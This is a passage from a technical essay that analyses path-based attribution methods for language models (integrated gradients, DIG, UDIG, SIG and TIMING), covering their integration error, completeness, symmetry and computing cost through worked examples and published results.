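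Enguehard is right about the integral, but a path that turns back makes the sum less accurate for a given number of points. Take $F(x) = x^2$ with baseline 0 and input 1, so the attribution should be 1. The path from the example, run from the baseline, visits 0, 1.2, 0.75 and 1. The gradients at the starts of the three steps are 0, 2.4 and 1.5, and the steps are 1.2, −0.45 and 0.25, so the sum is −0.71. Three equal steps straight from 0 to 1 give 0.67. Both sums approach 1 as the number of points grows, but the error is much larger on the path that turns back.

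Enguehard also cites Lundstrom and colleagues as showing that implementation invariance, completeness and sensitivity hold on paths that are not monotone. Only part of sensitivity holds on such paths, because the requirement about inputs that differ from the baseline in a single feature needs a monotone path, as described above. If DIG's path turns back, a word identical to the baseline could receive a score.

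Lundstrom and colleagues identify another property that such paths can lose, which they call non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as features move from baseline to input, then no feature should get a negative attribution. Monotone paths always satisfy this, because each term in the integral multiplies a non-negative gradient by a step toward the input. A path that turns back can violate it. Let $F = x_1 x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), and suppose the path goes through (0, 1) and then (1, 1). Then $x_1$ gets an attribution of 1 and $x_2$ gets −1, although $F$ never decreases in either feature over the unit square.

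They also prove the converse that, for functions with continuous gradients, only monotone path methods and averages of them satisfy completeness, linearity, zero attribution for ignored features and non-decreasing positivity. (Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions.) So monotonicity does have a benefit, though not the one Sanyal and Ren wanted it for. Giving up that benefit probably matters little for language models, because there is no reason to expect a classifier's output to rise steadily in each of several hundred embedding coordinates. Lundstrom and colleagues note that non-monotone paths are useful. When an input moves in a straight line, the values of neurons inside the network trace a path that may not be monotone, and researchers use that path to attribute the output to neurons.

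### More points, larger errors

Users of IG can reduce Delta by adding points. In DIG this made the error worse. Sanyal and Ren measured Delta as a percentage for both methods on DistilBERT with sentences from SST2, using MaxCount for DIG:

| Interpolation points | Delta, IG | Delta, DIG |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1% | 2.3% |
| 30 | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| 300 | 0.7% | 11.0% |

Adding points in IG makes the grid finer on the same line, whereas each additional point in DIG comes from another round of AnchorSearch, so the path visits more anchor words and changes. Changing $m$ also changes every coordinate that Monotonize replaces, because $m$ appears in its formula. Sanyal and Ren attribute the rising error to the path growing longer, which makes it harder to approximate.

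That explanation has a gap if the path really is monotone. No coordinate turns back, so each covers exactly the distance between its baseline value and its real value, however many steps it takes. The total movement across all coordinates is therefore fixed, and taking more steps makes the average step smaller. The path's Euclidean length can still grow as it gains corners. With BERT's 768 dimensions, a path that moves one coordinate at a time can be up to about 28 times as long as the straight line. But the average movement per step still shrinks, which would normally reduce the error.

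The jump at the baseline end could keep Delta from falling as $m$ grows, but it doesn't explain why Delta rose almost fivefold. Suppose each round starts from the adjusted point and Monotonize replaces a given coordinate every time. After the $m-2$ rounds between the two ends, a fraction $(1 - 1/m)^{m-2}$ of that coordinate's distance to the baseline remains. This is 43% for 10 points, 39% for 30 and 37% for 300. The final jump therefore hardly shrinks as $m$ grows, and the error it causes may not disappear.

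A path that turns back has no fixed total movement, so additional rounds can keep lengthening it. We would expect Delta to rise on such a path, but the rise could also have another cause, since a longer chain of anchors passes through other parts of the embedding space, where the gradient may change faster. The low Delta of 2.3% for 10 points doesn't guarantee that the individual word scores are accurate, because Delta checks only the total, and large errors in single steps can cancel.

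To reduce the error without changing the route, Sanyal and Ren insert the midpoint between every two consecutive points. They do this up-sampling $f$ times, and each round nearly doubles the number of points, from 30 to 59, then 117, then 233.

| Up-sampling rounds $f$ | Points on the path | Delta | WAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 4.9% | 0.227 |
| 1 | 59 | 3.7% | 0.230 |
| 2 | 117 | 2.8% | 0.232 |
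| 3 | 233 | 1.9% | 0.233 |

The inserted points are blends of their neighbors, like the points on IG's line, but most lie so close to existing points that WAE barely changes. Delta falls by a quarter to a third per round. For $F = x^2$, halving every step halves the error exactly, so delta's slower decline suggests that the model's gradient changes sharply within some of the steps. On the same data, IG reached an error of 1.2% with only 100 points, which is lower than DIG's error with 233 points.

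The length of the neighbor lists also affects Delta. With $m = 30$, Delta was 21.4% for lists of 10 words, 14.2% for 100, 8.5% for 300 and 4.9% for 500. WAE ranged from 0.227 to 0.310 with no steady trend. Sanyal and Ren conclude that neighborhood size matters little for explanation quality as long as Delta is low enough, but only the largest of the six list sizes they report meets their 5% threshold.

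### What the search costs

For a sentence of $n$ words, the search takes time proportional to $n \times m \times K$. With 25 words, 30 points and lists of 500, the algorithm examines 375,000 candidate words, comparing every coordinate of each one with the current word and the baseline. A computer can process the words of the sentence in parallel, and also the candidates within a list, but it must process the points along a path in order because each anchor determines which list comes next. Computing the gradients takes no longer than in IG for the same number of points.

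Sinha Roy and Kundu found that DIG took about twice as long as IG when both used 30 points. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, compared ways to score words in a RoBERTa-based model of agency, which measures how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. They left out DIG because searching for nearby words takes a lot of computation and because Sanyal and Ren's results on RoBERTa showed no consistent improvement over IG.

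### Uniform discretized integrated gradients

Sinha Roy and Kundu object that DIG controls neither where its points go nor how they spread out. Since each anchor depends on the one before, the points can bunch up near the input word or drift far from both ends. Their variant, uniform discretized integrated gradients (UDIG), ties the search to the straight line in four steps:

1. Place evenly spaced points on the line between the baseline and the word's embedding, as IG does.
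2. Find the $k$ real words nearest to each of these points.
3. Choose one of them as the anchor word, using either Greedy or MaxCount.
4. Adjust the anchor with Monotonize and use the result as the interpolation point.

UDIG computes attributions with the same sum over uneven steps as DIG, then divides them by their norm, which leaves the ranking of the words unchanged. It uses the mask token as the baseline instead of the padding token.

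A poor anchor in UDIG affects only one point, because the next search starts from its own place on the line. The path therefore has to move roughly toward the baseline, though it can still turn back locally. Sinha Roy and Kundu's condition requires each point to lie between the baseline and the input in every coordinate, but consecutive points don't have to be in order. Neighboring places on the line will often have overlapping lists of candidates, so the anchor for one place can lie slightly beyond the anchor for the next.

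With 30 points each, UDIG took six times as long as IG and three times as long as DIG. DIG can look up neighbors in a precomputed table, because every search starts from a real word. UDIG has to search the vocabulary for each of its evenly spaced points, because they aren't words. Sinha Roy and Kundu also compared the methods at equal running time, which allowed 60 points for IG, 30 for DIG and 10 for UDIG. On their benchmark, UDIG did about as well with 10 points as with 30.

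They also report the median Delta for DIG and UDIG with one round of up-sampling. IMDB contains longer film reviews, Rotten Tomatoes contains single sentences from reviews, and SQuAD contains questions with passages where the model must mark the start and end of the answer.

| Dataset and model | Median Delta, DIG | Median Delta, UDIG |
|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | 33% | 25% |
| SST2, BERT | 44% | 26% |
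| IMDB, DistilBERT | 30% | 20% |
| IMDB, BERT | 110% | 15% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | 35% | 31% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | 72% | 26% |
| SQuAD, BERT, start of answer | 37% | 19% |
| SQuAD, BERT, end of answer | 38% | 20% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with Sanyal and Ren's threshold of 5%. For DistilBERT on SST2 with one round of up-sampling, they report an average Delta of 3.7%, while Sinha Roy and Kundu report a median of 33%. The difference between an average and a median can't account for this, because if half of all sentences have an error of at least 33%, the average error is at least 16.5%, unless errors of opposite sign cancel.

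More likely, the two papers calculate the percentage differently, since their word scores seem to match. Log-odds measures how much the model's confidence drops when the highest-scoring words are removed. Both papers report a log-odds score of −1.229 for this setting, so the two runs probably ranked the words in the same way. Sanyal and Ren may have averaged signed errors, or divided by something other than the total change in output. Their comparison between IG and DIG would then still be valid if they treated both methods alike, but the 5% would not mean that a typical sentence's scores add up to within 5% of the correct total.

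UDIG's errors are also large. A median of 25% means that for half of the sentences, the scores miss the required total by a quarter or more. Sinha Roy and Kundu read the lower figures for UDIG as support for their claim that DIG's paths lead to poor attributions. But UDIG also uses a different baseline, and the percentage depends on the change in output between baseline and input. They found that the model's output was 0.05 for 25 mask tokens and 0.80 for 25 padding tokens. If the output for the padding baseline is close to the output for the real sentence, the total change is small, and a modest error becomes a large percentage. Some of the gap between DIG and UDIG may therefore come from the baseline, and separating its effect from that of the paths would require running both methods from the same baseline.

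## Moving one word at a time: sequential integrated gradients

DIG keeps the interpolation points closer to real words than IG does, but Enguehard objects that both methods change all the words at once. The interpolated words may together form a sentence with no clear meaning, or with a very different meaning from the original. Because models such as BERT usually evaluate whole sentences, Enguehard wants to compute gradients on inputs that stay as close as possible to the sentence being explained.

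### One run for each word

SIG scores the words separately. To score "good" in "the movie was good", it replaces only "good" with the baseline embedding, then moves it back to its real value in a straight line. The other three words keep their real embeddings throughout. SIG then does the same for "the", "movie" and "was". With the invented embeddings from the first section, the model receives these vectors at 30% of the way:

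| Word | IG | SIG, scoring "movie" | SIG, scoring "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0.29, 0.31) | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.1) |
| movie | (0.50, 0.10) | (0.50, 0.10) | (1.2, −0.6) |
| was | (0.26, 0.37) | (0.4, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.3) |
| good | (−0.10, 0.70) | (−0.8, 1.4) | (−0.10, 0.70) |

Write $b$ for the baseline embedding and $\bar{x}^{w}$ for the sentence in which $b$ replaces word $w$ and nothing else changes. For coordinate $j$ of word $w$,

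$$\mathrm{SIG}_{w,j}(x) = (x_{w,j} - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x}^{w} + \alpha\,(x - \bar{x}^{w})\big)}{\partial x_{w,j}}\, d\alpha$$

The difference $x - \bar{x}^{w}$ is zero for every word except $w$, so $\alpha$ moves only that word. In practice a sum over $m$ points replaces the integral, as in IG. SIG then adds up the coordinates of each word and divides by a norm, which puts the scores of a sentence on a common scale:

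$$s_w = \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{w,j}(x)}{\lVert \mathrm{SIG} \rVert}$$

As in UDIG, the division keeps the ranking but removes information about how much the output changed. The SIG function in tint returns the attributions before both of these steps, so users who want the size of the effect can skip the division.

SIG changes the starting point as well as the route. IG and DIG can start from the same baseline sentence, whereas SIG starts from a different one for each word. The sentence's meaning can still change along the route, for example when "not" is missing from "the movie was not good", but that change comes from the word SIG is scoring.

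The moving word passes through the same vectors as in IG, as the table shows for "good", so SIG has the same WAE as IG when the baseline and points are the same. SIG addresses implausible combinations of words but not embeddings that lie far from every real word. Moving one word at a time along a chain of anchor words would address both problems. Enguehard implemented this combination of SIG and DIG but left it out of the paper.

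### The case for the mask token

Enguehard recommends the mask token as the baseline for both SIG and IG. Models like BERT are trained with the mask token in place of any word, so its embedding should ideally be about equally close to all words. The padding token's embedding is untrained and may be closer to some words than to others.

The argument about distance is weaker than the argument about training. Learning to fill in masked words doesn't require the mask embedding to be equally far from all words, and Enguehard reports no distances that would test this. The argument about training fits SIG better than IG, because a sentence with one masked word resembles the model's training data more than IG's baseline of nothing but mask tokens does. Even in SIG, only the starting point has this advantage, because the model never trained on a blend of "good" and the mask token.

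In Enguehard's experiments, IG did much better with the mask token than with padding, while SIG did about equally well with either in most settings. Aghababaei and colleagues, however, got poor results with the mask token when they applied IG to their RoBERTa-based model of agency. They compared it with zeros, padding and the average embedding on four collections of text. The differences were small, but the mask token consistently did worst in tests of whether the highest-scoring words drove the output. Inaccurate integration can't explain this, because the mask token had the smallest integration error. The best baseline seems to depend on the model and the task.

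### Left-to-right models

BERT processes a sentence in both directions, whereas models such as GPT-2 process text from left to right and have no mask token. For these models, Enguehard suggests using the padding token instead and scoring each word with the earlier words in place and the later words masked. Enguehard gives this proposal only one sentence and doesn't explain what masking the later words means.

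If it means replacing them with the baseline embedding, the score of word $w$ before normalization is

$$F(x_1,\dots,x_w,b,\dots,b) - F(x_1,\dots,x_{w-1},b,\dots,b)$$

These scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ over the sentence because all the other terms cancel. This version therefore satisfies completeness for the whole sentence, unlike ordinary SIG. It is a path method whose path restores the words from left to right, but its scores depend on word order. For $F = x_1 x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the first word gets 0 and the second gets 1, although the two contribute equally.

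Masking could also mean cutting off the later words. *Time Interpret* (Enguehard, 2023), which describes the tint library, introduces a method of this kind for time series, called temporal integrated gradients. To score the measurement at time $t$, the method crops the series after $t$, keeps all earlier measurements at their real values and moves only the measurement at $t$. The scores no longer cancel when we add them, because a series that ends in a baseline value is a different input from one that ends a step earlier. The paper gives no test results for the method.

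Neither version is needed to explain which word a model predicts next. The whole prompt comes before the predicted word, so SIG can keep all of it in place except the word it is scoring. *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) lists SIG among the methods that Inseq supports for text generators. Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) used Inseq in *Noiser* to compare SIG with IG and other methods on six left-to-right models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Their test hides parts of each word's embedding at random, in proportion to the word's score, and measures the effect on the prediction. They report the logarithm of the result relative to random scores, so zero means a method did no better than chance.

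| Task | IG, average | SIG, average | Models on which SIG did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a fact (Known) | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0 of 6 |
| Predicting a word related to one far back in the text (LongRA) | 2.25 | 1.36 | 0 of 6 |
| Continuing a biography (WikiBio) | 1.78 | 2.55 | 5 of 6 |

On LongRA, the two Gemma models have identical scores to four decimal places under both methods, so one set may be a copying error. Even excluding that set, SIG did worse than IG on every model in the first two tasks. Keeping the rest of the prompt intact evidently does not guarantee better scores on these models.

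### Completeness for words, but not for sentences

Each run of SIG is an ordinary IG run on a function of one word, so completeness holds within the run:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{w,j}(x) = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^{w})$$

The right-hand side is the word's leave-one-out score. Dividing by the norm breaks the equality, so it applies only to the raw attributions.

SIG's word scores need not add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, where $x'$ is a sentence made up entirely of baseline tokens. For $F = x_1 x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), removing either word takes the output from 1 to 0, so SIG gives each word a score of 1. The scores sum to 2, but the output changes by only 1 between baseline and input. For $F = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ with the same baseline and input, either word alone produces the full output, so SIG gives both words 0 and the sum falls short by 1. IG gives each word ½ in both examples.

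On BERT with SST2, Enguehard measured a Delta of 4.82 for SIG at 50 steps, compared with 0.304 for IG. IG's Delta is an integration error, which more steps reduce. But most of SIG's Delta comes from words that depend on or duplicate each other, and no number of steps would remove it. With only 10 steps, SIG's Delta was 4.93, almost the same as with 50.

Users of SIG therefore can't use Delta to check whether the number of steps is high enough. *Source code for tint.attr.seq_ig*, the page with tint's implementation, shows that the library still computes Delta from the whole baseline sentence, and its documentation describes the result as the error of the approximation. A proper check would compare each word's sum with $F(x) - F(\bar{x}^{w})$. This requires one additional model run per word and one for the full sentence, but no gradients.

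### Sensitivity and symmetry

SIG satisfies implementation invariance and gives zero attribution to features that the function ignores, for the same reasons as IG. It also satisfies the other requirement of sensitivity. If the input and the baseline sentence differ in a single feature, SIG's run for the word that contains it is the same as IG's run for the whole sentence, so SIG attributes the whole change in output to that feature.

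Enguehard uses "sensitivity" for a different property, which follows from completeness within a run. If replacing a word with the baseline leaves the output unchanged, the word's score is zero. IG lacks this property. In the molecule experiments described above, IG gave a positive attribution to a carbon atom whose removal did not change the output. SIG, applied to whole atoms, would have given that atom zero. But the property also gives both words a score of zero for $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, even though together they account for the entire output.

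On symmetry, Enguehard reaches a correct conclusion from an example that doesn't support it. The example is a model of two words with $F(x_1, x_2) = F(x_2, x_1)$ and a sentence in which both words are the same, $x_1 = x_2 = a$. SIG starts from $(b, a)$ for the first word and from $(a, b)$ for the second. Enguehard argues that because these baselines differ, the scores are equal only if $a$ is itself the mask token. But the raw scores are

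$$F(a,a) - F(b,a) \quad\text{and}\quad F(a,a) - F(a,b)$$

Since $F(b,a) = F(a,b)$, they are equal for any word $a$. The attributions of the individual coordinates also match, because the two runs are mirror images.

A counterexample needs words with more than one coordinate. Let the first word be $(p, q)$ and the second $(r, s)$, and let $F = p\,q\,r$. All coordinates are 0 in the baseline and 1 in the input. Swapping $p$ and $r$ never changes $F$, so symmetry requires equal attributions for them. When SIG scores the first word, $p$ and $q$ rise together as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, while $r$ stays at 1, so the gradient for $p$ is $qr = \alpha$, which averages ½. When SIG scores the second word, $p$ and $q$ stay at 1, so the gradient for $r$ is 1 throughout. The attributions are ½ for $p$ and 1 for $r$, whereas IG gives ⅓ to each.

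SIG breaks symmetry here because $p$ moves together with $q$, while $r$ moves with $s$, and $s$ has no effect on the output. Two coordinates of the same word always move in the same run, so SIG preserves symmetry between them, as Enguehard shows. The failure may matter little in practice, because readers look at word scores, not single coordinates. Both words in this example get a score of 1.

### What SIG costs

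IG needs $m$ runs of the network for a sentence of any length, but SIG needs $m$ runs for every word. The *Source code for tint.attr.seq_ig* page shows a loop over the positions in the text, where each pass computes gradients for the whole sentence and keeps those of one word. At 50 steps, a 25-word sentence takes 1,250 runs, compared with 50 for IG. Each run also takes more computation on a longer text, so the total grows at least as fast as the square of the length.

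Enguehard used one Nvidia T4 graphics card and needed about an hour per model for each of SST2 and Rotten Tomatoes. For 2,000 of the longer IMDB reviews, SIG took about five days on BERT and on RoBERTa, or more than three and a half minutes per review, and two days on DistilBERT.

SIG's better results could come from the additional computation. To test this, Enguehard reduced SIG to 10 steps and gave IG as many runs as SIG needed, either 250 for every sentence or 10 times the number of words. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted probability after masking the 20% of words with the highest scores. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those words. More negative log-odds are better.

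| Method, steps | Runs for 25 words | Log-odds | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, 50 | 50 | −0.981 | 0.345 | 0.352 |
| IG, 250 | 250 | −0.999 | 0.352 | 0.355 |
| IG, 10 per word | 250 | −0.998 | 0.351 | 0.352 |
| SIG, 10 | 250 | −1.14 | 0.373 | 0.322 |
| SIG, 50 | 1,250 | −1.19 | 0.392 | 0.312 |

IG hardly improved with five times as many runs, so too little computation doesn't explain why it did worse. With equal computation, SIG was still ahead on all three measures, though its lead in comprehensiveness over IG at 250 steps was only about half its lead at 50 steps. Enguehard recommends SIG with fewer steps for long texts, but the comparison covers one model and one dataset of short sentences. Even 10 steps would mean 3,000 runs for a 300-word review.

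Aghababaei and colleagues decided that SIG wasn't worth the extra computing time. On tweets of 2 to 14 tokens, with 300 steps for both methods, SIG took 4.66 seconds per text, compared with 0.45 for IG. SIG improved on IG only in comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to about 10 tokens. For longer texts, they cut SIG to 50 steps and left IG at 300. This probably didn't put SIG at much of a disadvantage, since their results for IG barely changed between 50 and 1,000 steps. They used zeros as the baseline for both methods, so their findings don't directly contradict Enguehard's results with the mask token.

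### Holding a random part of the input in place

*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) uses a method between the extremes of moving everything and moving one word. It applies to time series, such as the measurements from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. The method holds a random part of the series at its real values and moves the rest.

They object to IG for two reasons. Scaling a whole series down toward zero can produce inputs unlike any in the training data, which is similar to Enguehard's objection. Scaling all values together also preserves the relationships between earlier and later values, so IG never measures the effect of breaking those relationships.

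Let $M$ be a table with a 1 for every value that moves and a 0 for every value that stays in place. With zeros as the baseline, the interpolation point is

$$z(\alpha) = \alpha\,(M \odot x) + (1 - M)\odot x$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the tables entry by entry. If $M$ contains only ones, this is the path of IG. If it has ones for a single word and zeros elsewhere, it is the path of SIG for that word. Jang and colleagues draw $M$ at random many times and average the attribution of each value over the draws in which it moves.

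In the example $F = x_1 x_2$, suppose each value moves with probability ½. When $x_1$ moves, $x_2$ also moves half of the time, which gives $x_1$ an attribution of ½. The other half of the time, $x_2$ stays at 1 and $x_1$ gets an attribution of 1. The average is ¾. The two attributions add up to 1.5, halfway between IG's 1 and SIG's 2, so this method does not satisfy completeness either.

In the final version, the values that stay in place form unbroken stretches of one variable, which keeps short-term patterns intact. Jang and colleagues also avoid repeating IG for every $M$ by drawing a new $M$ at each interpolation point, which gives the same average over many draws. The method needs about as many model runs as IG, however long the series is, and takes 0.04 seconds per patient.

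To compare methods, Jang and colleagues set the highest-ranked values to zero one at a time, so that opposite effects wouldn't cancel, and added up the sizes of the resulting changes in the prediction. For deaths in intensive care, the total was 0.342 for IG, at most 0.354 when randomly chosen single values stayed in place, and 0.366 when randomly chosen stretches did. These gains are small, given standard errors of about 0.02. The total rose from 0.752 to 1.578 on boiler-fault data, but only from 0.405 to 0.409 on freezer readings.

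For text, the stretches could be phrases, which would keep much of each sentence intact without SIG's separate run for every word. However, Jang and colleagues tested only time series.

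## What a change of path can and cannot alter

To get more faithful word scores, Sanyal and Ren replaced the straight path of integrated gradients (IG) with a bent one, and Enguehard moved one word's embedding at a time. The gradient theorem, which extends the fundamental theorem of calculus from functions of one variable to paths in many dimensions, limits what either change can do.

### The total depends only on the endpoints

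Applied to a path $\gamma$ from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, the theorem gives completeness, as the chain-rule argument above did. Grouping the coordinates by word turns the total into a sum of word scores:

$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_w s_w, \qquad s_w = \int_0^1 \nabla_w F(\gamma(t))\cdot\gamma_w'(t)\,dt$$

Here $\nabla_w F$ contains the derivatives for the coordinates of word $w$, and $\gamma_w$ is that word's path. Each word's score depends on the path, but the total does not. If IG and DIG start from the same baseline and one word's exact score is 0.1 higher under DIG, the other words' exact scores must be lower by a total of 0.1.

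A different baseline does change the total of the scores, as with the mask and padding tokens in Sinha Roy and Kundu's experiments. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of attribution methods, gives the total as $f(x)$, which is correct if the path starts where the output is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero because the scores then divide up the output itself.

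The speed of travel along the path makes no difference either. If all words speed up or slow down together, the model is evaluated along the same points, and every word keeps the same score. The path can affect the scores only by changing which vectors each word passes through or how far each word has moved when the others reach a given point.

### A word that moves alone

When SIG scores word $w$, the other words don't move, so their terms in the sum are zero. As noted above, completeness within the run makes the exact score, before normalization, equal to the leave-one-out score:

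$$s_w = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^w)$$

By the gradient theorem, this score is the same for a straight line, a zigzag through real words and a route that doubles back.

The identity is older than SIG. Sundararajan and colleagues noted that if the input and the baseline differ in only one variable, completeness assigns the whole difference in output to that variable. The closest earlier statement is by Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They studied occlusion, which replaces one feature at a time with zero and records the change in output, and wrote its score as an integral:

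$$F(x) - F(x_{[x_i=0]}) = x_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\tilde{x})}{\partial \tilde{x}_i}\bigg|_{\tilde{x}\,=\,x_{[x_i=\alpha x_i]}}\,d\alpha$$

The subscript in brackets means that feature $i$ takes the given value while the others stay unchanged. The right-hand side is the SIG formula for a word with a single coordinate and a zero baseline. For words with many coordinates, the identity follows from the completeness equation in Enguehard's paper. The paper does not mention that the right-hand side can be computed without gradients. Enguehard cites Ancona and colleagues for a different point, that DeepLIFT approximates IG.

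Calculating leave-one-out scores directly takes much less computation than approximating them with SIG. A 25-word sentence needs 26 forward passes, one for the full sentence and one with each word replaced. SIG with 10 steps needs 250 gradient evaluations, each with a forward and a backward pass, to approximate the same 25 scores. In Enguehard's comparison, SIG did somewhat better with 50 steps than with 10. Both settings approximate the same exact scores, so the difference comes from integration error. Exact leave-one-out scores would probably do about as well as SIG with 50 steps, but the comparison did not include them.

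By the same identity, SIG's exact word scores would not change if it used DIG's path with the same baseline, so the anchor words could only affect the numerical error. They would probably increase it, because DIG had larger errors than IG in Sanyal and Ren's tests with 30 or more points. According to *Source code for tint.attr.seq_ig*, SIG by default uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a rule for placing and weighting the points that is very accurate for smooth functions. The corners of a zigzag path would make it less accurate. Enguehard put results for the combination in the code repository instead of the paper, on the grounds that paths need not be monotone. A stronger reason to leave it out is that any difference from plain SIG would come from the approximation.

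For the same reason, word-approximation error does not affect exact SIG scores, which depend only on the two ends of the path, the word and the baseline. If the baseline is a mask or padding token, both ends are token sequences that the model can receive in normal use. Two models that give the same output for every token sequence, including those with mask tokens, therefore get identical SIG word scores. Their IG scores may still differ, because the models can give different outputs for blended embeddings, as Matuszek and colleagues' two molecule networks did.

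The identity applies to a word's total attribution, not to its individual coordinates. Take a word with coordinates $p$ and $q$ that both rise from 0 to 1, and let $F = pq$. A straight path attributes ½ to each coordinate. If $p$ moves first and $q$ second, $p$ gets 0 and $q$ gets 1. Both paths give a sum of 1, but the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) is 0.71 for the straight path and 1 for the second. Some users of SIG take this norm, as Schoinaki did in a bachelor's thesis on Ithaca, a network that dates ancient Greek inscriptions. The resulting scores depend on the path and lose their sign, so they are not leave-one-out scores.

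This may help explain a puzzling result. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues ran SIG and occlusion as separate methods on their six left-to-right models, and occlusion had the higher average faithfulness on all three tasks:

| Task | SIG, average | Occlusion, average | Models on which occlusion did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.26 | 0.46 | 4 of 6 |
| LongRA | 1.36 | 3.01 | 5 of 6 |
| WikiBio | 2.55 | 3.67 | 5 of 6 |

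If both methods had used the same baseline and output and summed the coordinates, their exact scores would have been equal. The gap must therefore come from a difference in these settings, from later processing of the scores, or from integration error. It can't come from a theoretical advantage of replacing a word in one step over moving it gradually.

### Words that contribute independently

When several words move together, the path can change their scores only if the words interact. Suppose the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each word. The gradient for a word then depends only on that word's own embedding, and its integral along any path equals the difference between the values of that word's function at the two ends. Each word therefore gets its leave-one-out score on every path, even if the interpolation points are far from all real words and the output rises and falls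 sharply along the way.

Ancona and colleagues found a model close to this case, a very shallow network tested on IMDB reviews. IG, occlusion and three other methods gave equivalent attributions for it, so they concluded that each word contributed to the output independently of its context. They also proved that all the methods they studied are the same for a linear model.

The unfamiliar embeddings that motivated DIG can therefore distort exact word scores only through interactions between words. BERT has such interactions because each layer combines information from the whole sentence. But if a word's effect is largely independent of the other words, changing the path cannot change its score much.

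How much words interact depends on whether the output being explained is the logit or the probability. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of two words, which run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real embedding, and suppose that a classifier's logit is $-2 + 4a + 4b$. For the logit, every path gives each word a score of 4. The probability is 0.12 with neither word, 0.88 with one and 0.998 with both, so adding the second word barely raises it. For the probability, IG gives each word 0.44, while the leave-one-out score is only 0.12. The two words look largely redundant even though their effects on the logit add up. A study that compares paths on probabilities may therefore find larger differences than one that uses logits.

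### Two words that need each other, and two that repeat each other

For two interacting words, a formula gives the effect of a change of path. Draw $a$ on the horizontal axis and $b$ on the vertical axis, and take two monotone paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1), one above the other. The first word's scores on the two paths differ by

$$s_a^{\text{upper}} - s_a^{\text{lower}} = \iint_R \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial a\,\partial b}\,da\,db$$

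where $R$ is the region between the paths. The mixed derivative measures how much the effect of one word changes as the other arrives. The second word's score changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, because the total is fixed.

One of Enguehard's example reviews contains both kinds of interaction. It calls a film a "hideous, confusing spectacle" that may put "the nail in the coffin" of future adaptations. Suppose $F$ measures how negative the review is, and the other words stay in place.

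"Nail" and "coffin" form an idiom that loses its meaning if either word is missing. The simplest model of this is $F = ab$, which is 1 only if both words are fully present. On the straight line, both strengths equal $t$, so each word gets $\int_0^1 t\,dt = ½$. Now let "nail" lag behind "coffin", with $a = t^2$ and $b = t$:

$$s_a = \int_0^1 b\,\frac{da}{dt}\,dt = \int_0^1 2t^2\,dt = \tfrac23, \qquad s_b = \int_0^1 a\,\frac{db}{dt}\,dt = \int_0^1 t^2\,dt = \tfrac13$$

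The lagging word, "nail", gets more attribution because most of its change comes when "coffin" is already near its final value. The area between the two paths is ⅙ and the mixed derivative is 1, so the formula gives the same increase, from ½ to ⅔.

"Hideous" and "confusing" are different, because either word is enough to make the review negative. We can model this with $F = a + b - ab$, which is 1 if at least one word is fully present. The straight line again gives ½ to each word. On the bent path,

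$$s_a = \int_0^1 (1-t)\,2t\,dt = \tfrac13, \qquad s_b = \int_0^1 (1-t^2)\,dt = \tfrac23$$

The mixed derivative is now −1, so lagging behind lowers the first word's attribution by ⅙. Most of that word's movement comes after the other word has made the review negative.

| Path | "nail" | "coffin" | "hideous" | "confusing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| First word lags ($a=t^2$, $b=t$) | ⅔ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅔ |
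| First word moves fully, then the second | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each word alone, the other in place (SIG) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows add up to 1 for each pair, as they must. IG gives the same scores for both pairs, so a reader can't tell whether both words were necessary or either was sufficient. SIG distinguishes the pairs, but its scores of zero for "hideous" and "confusing" could lead a reader to think that neither word mattered. Removing both words at once would reveal their joint effect. The gradient theorem also implies that the combined score of a phrase that moves as a unit is the drop in output when the whole phrase is replaced, which takes one additional forward pass to compute.

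Real classifiers won't behave this neatly. "Coffin" probably sounds negative on its own, and when it is masked, a model like BERT could easily predict it from "the nail in the". Masking the word might then hardly change the output, and SIG would give it a score near zero even though the idiom depends on it.

Changing the path can even reverse the sign of a word's score. In "not bad", let $a$ be the strength of "not" and $b$ the strength of "bad", and let the positive sentiment be $F = -b + 2ab$. The sentiment is −1 for "bad" alone, 0 for "not" alone, and 1 for the phrase. IG gives "not" a score of 1 and "bad" a score of 0. The score for "bad" becomes −⅓ if "not" lags behind as in the table, and +⅓ if "bad" lags in the same way. SIG gives "bad" a score of 1, because removing it from "not bad" lowers the sentiment from 1 to 0.

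DIG changes the vectors each word passes through as well as the timing, so the output for given strengths $a$ and $b$ changes too. But the four corners of the square, where each word is either fully present or fully absent, stay the same. These corners determine the total and the leave-one-out scores, so DIG can only change how the joint effect is divided between the words.

### No single score covers every group of words

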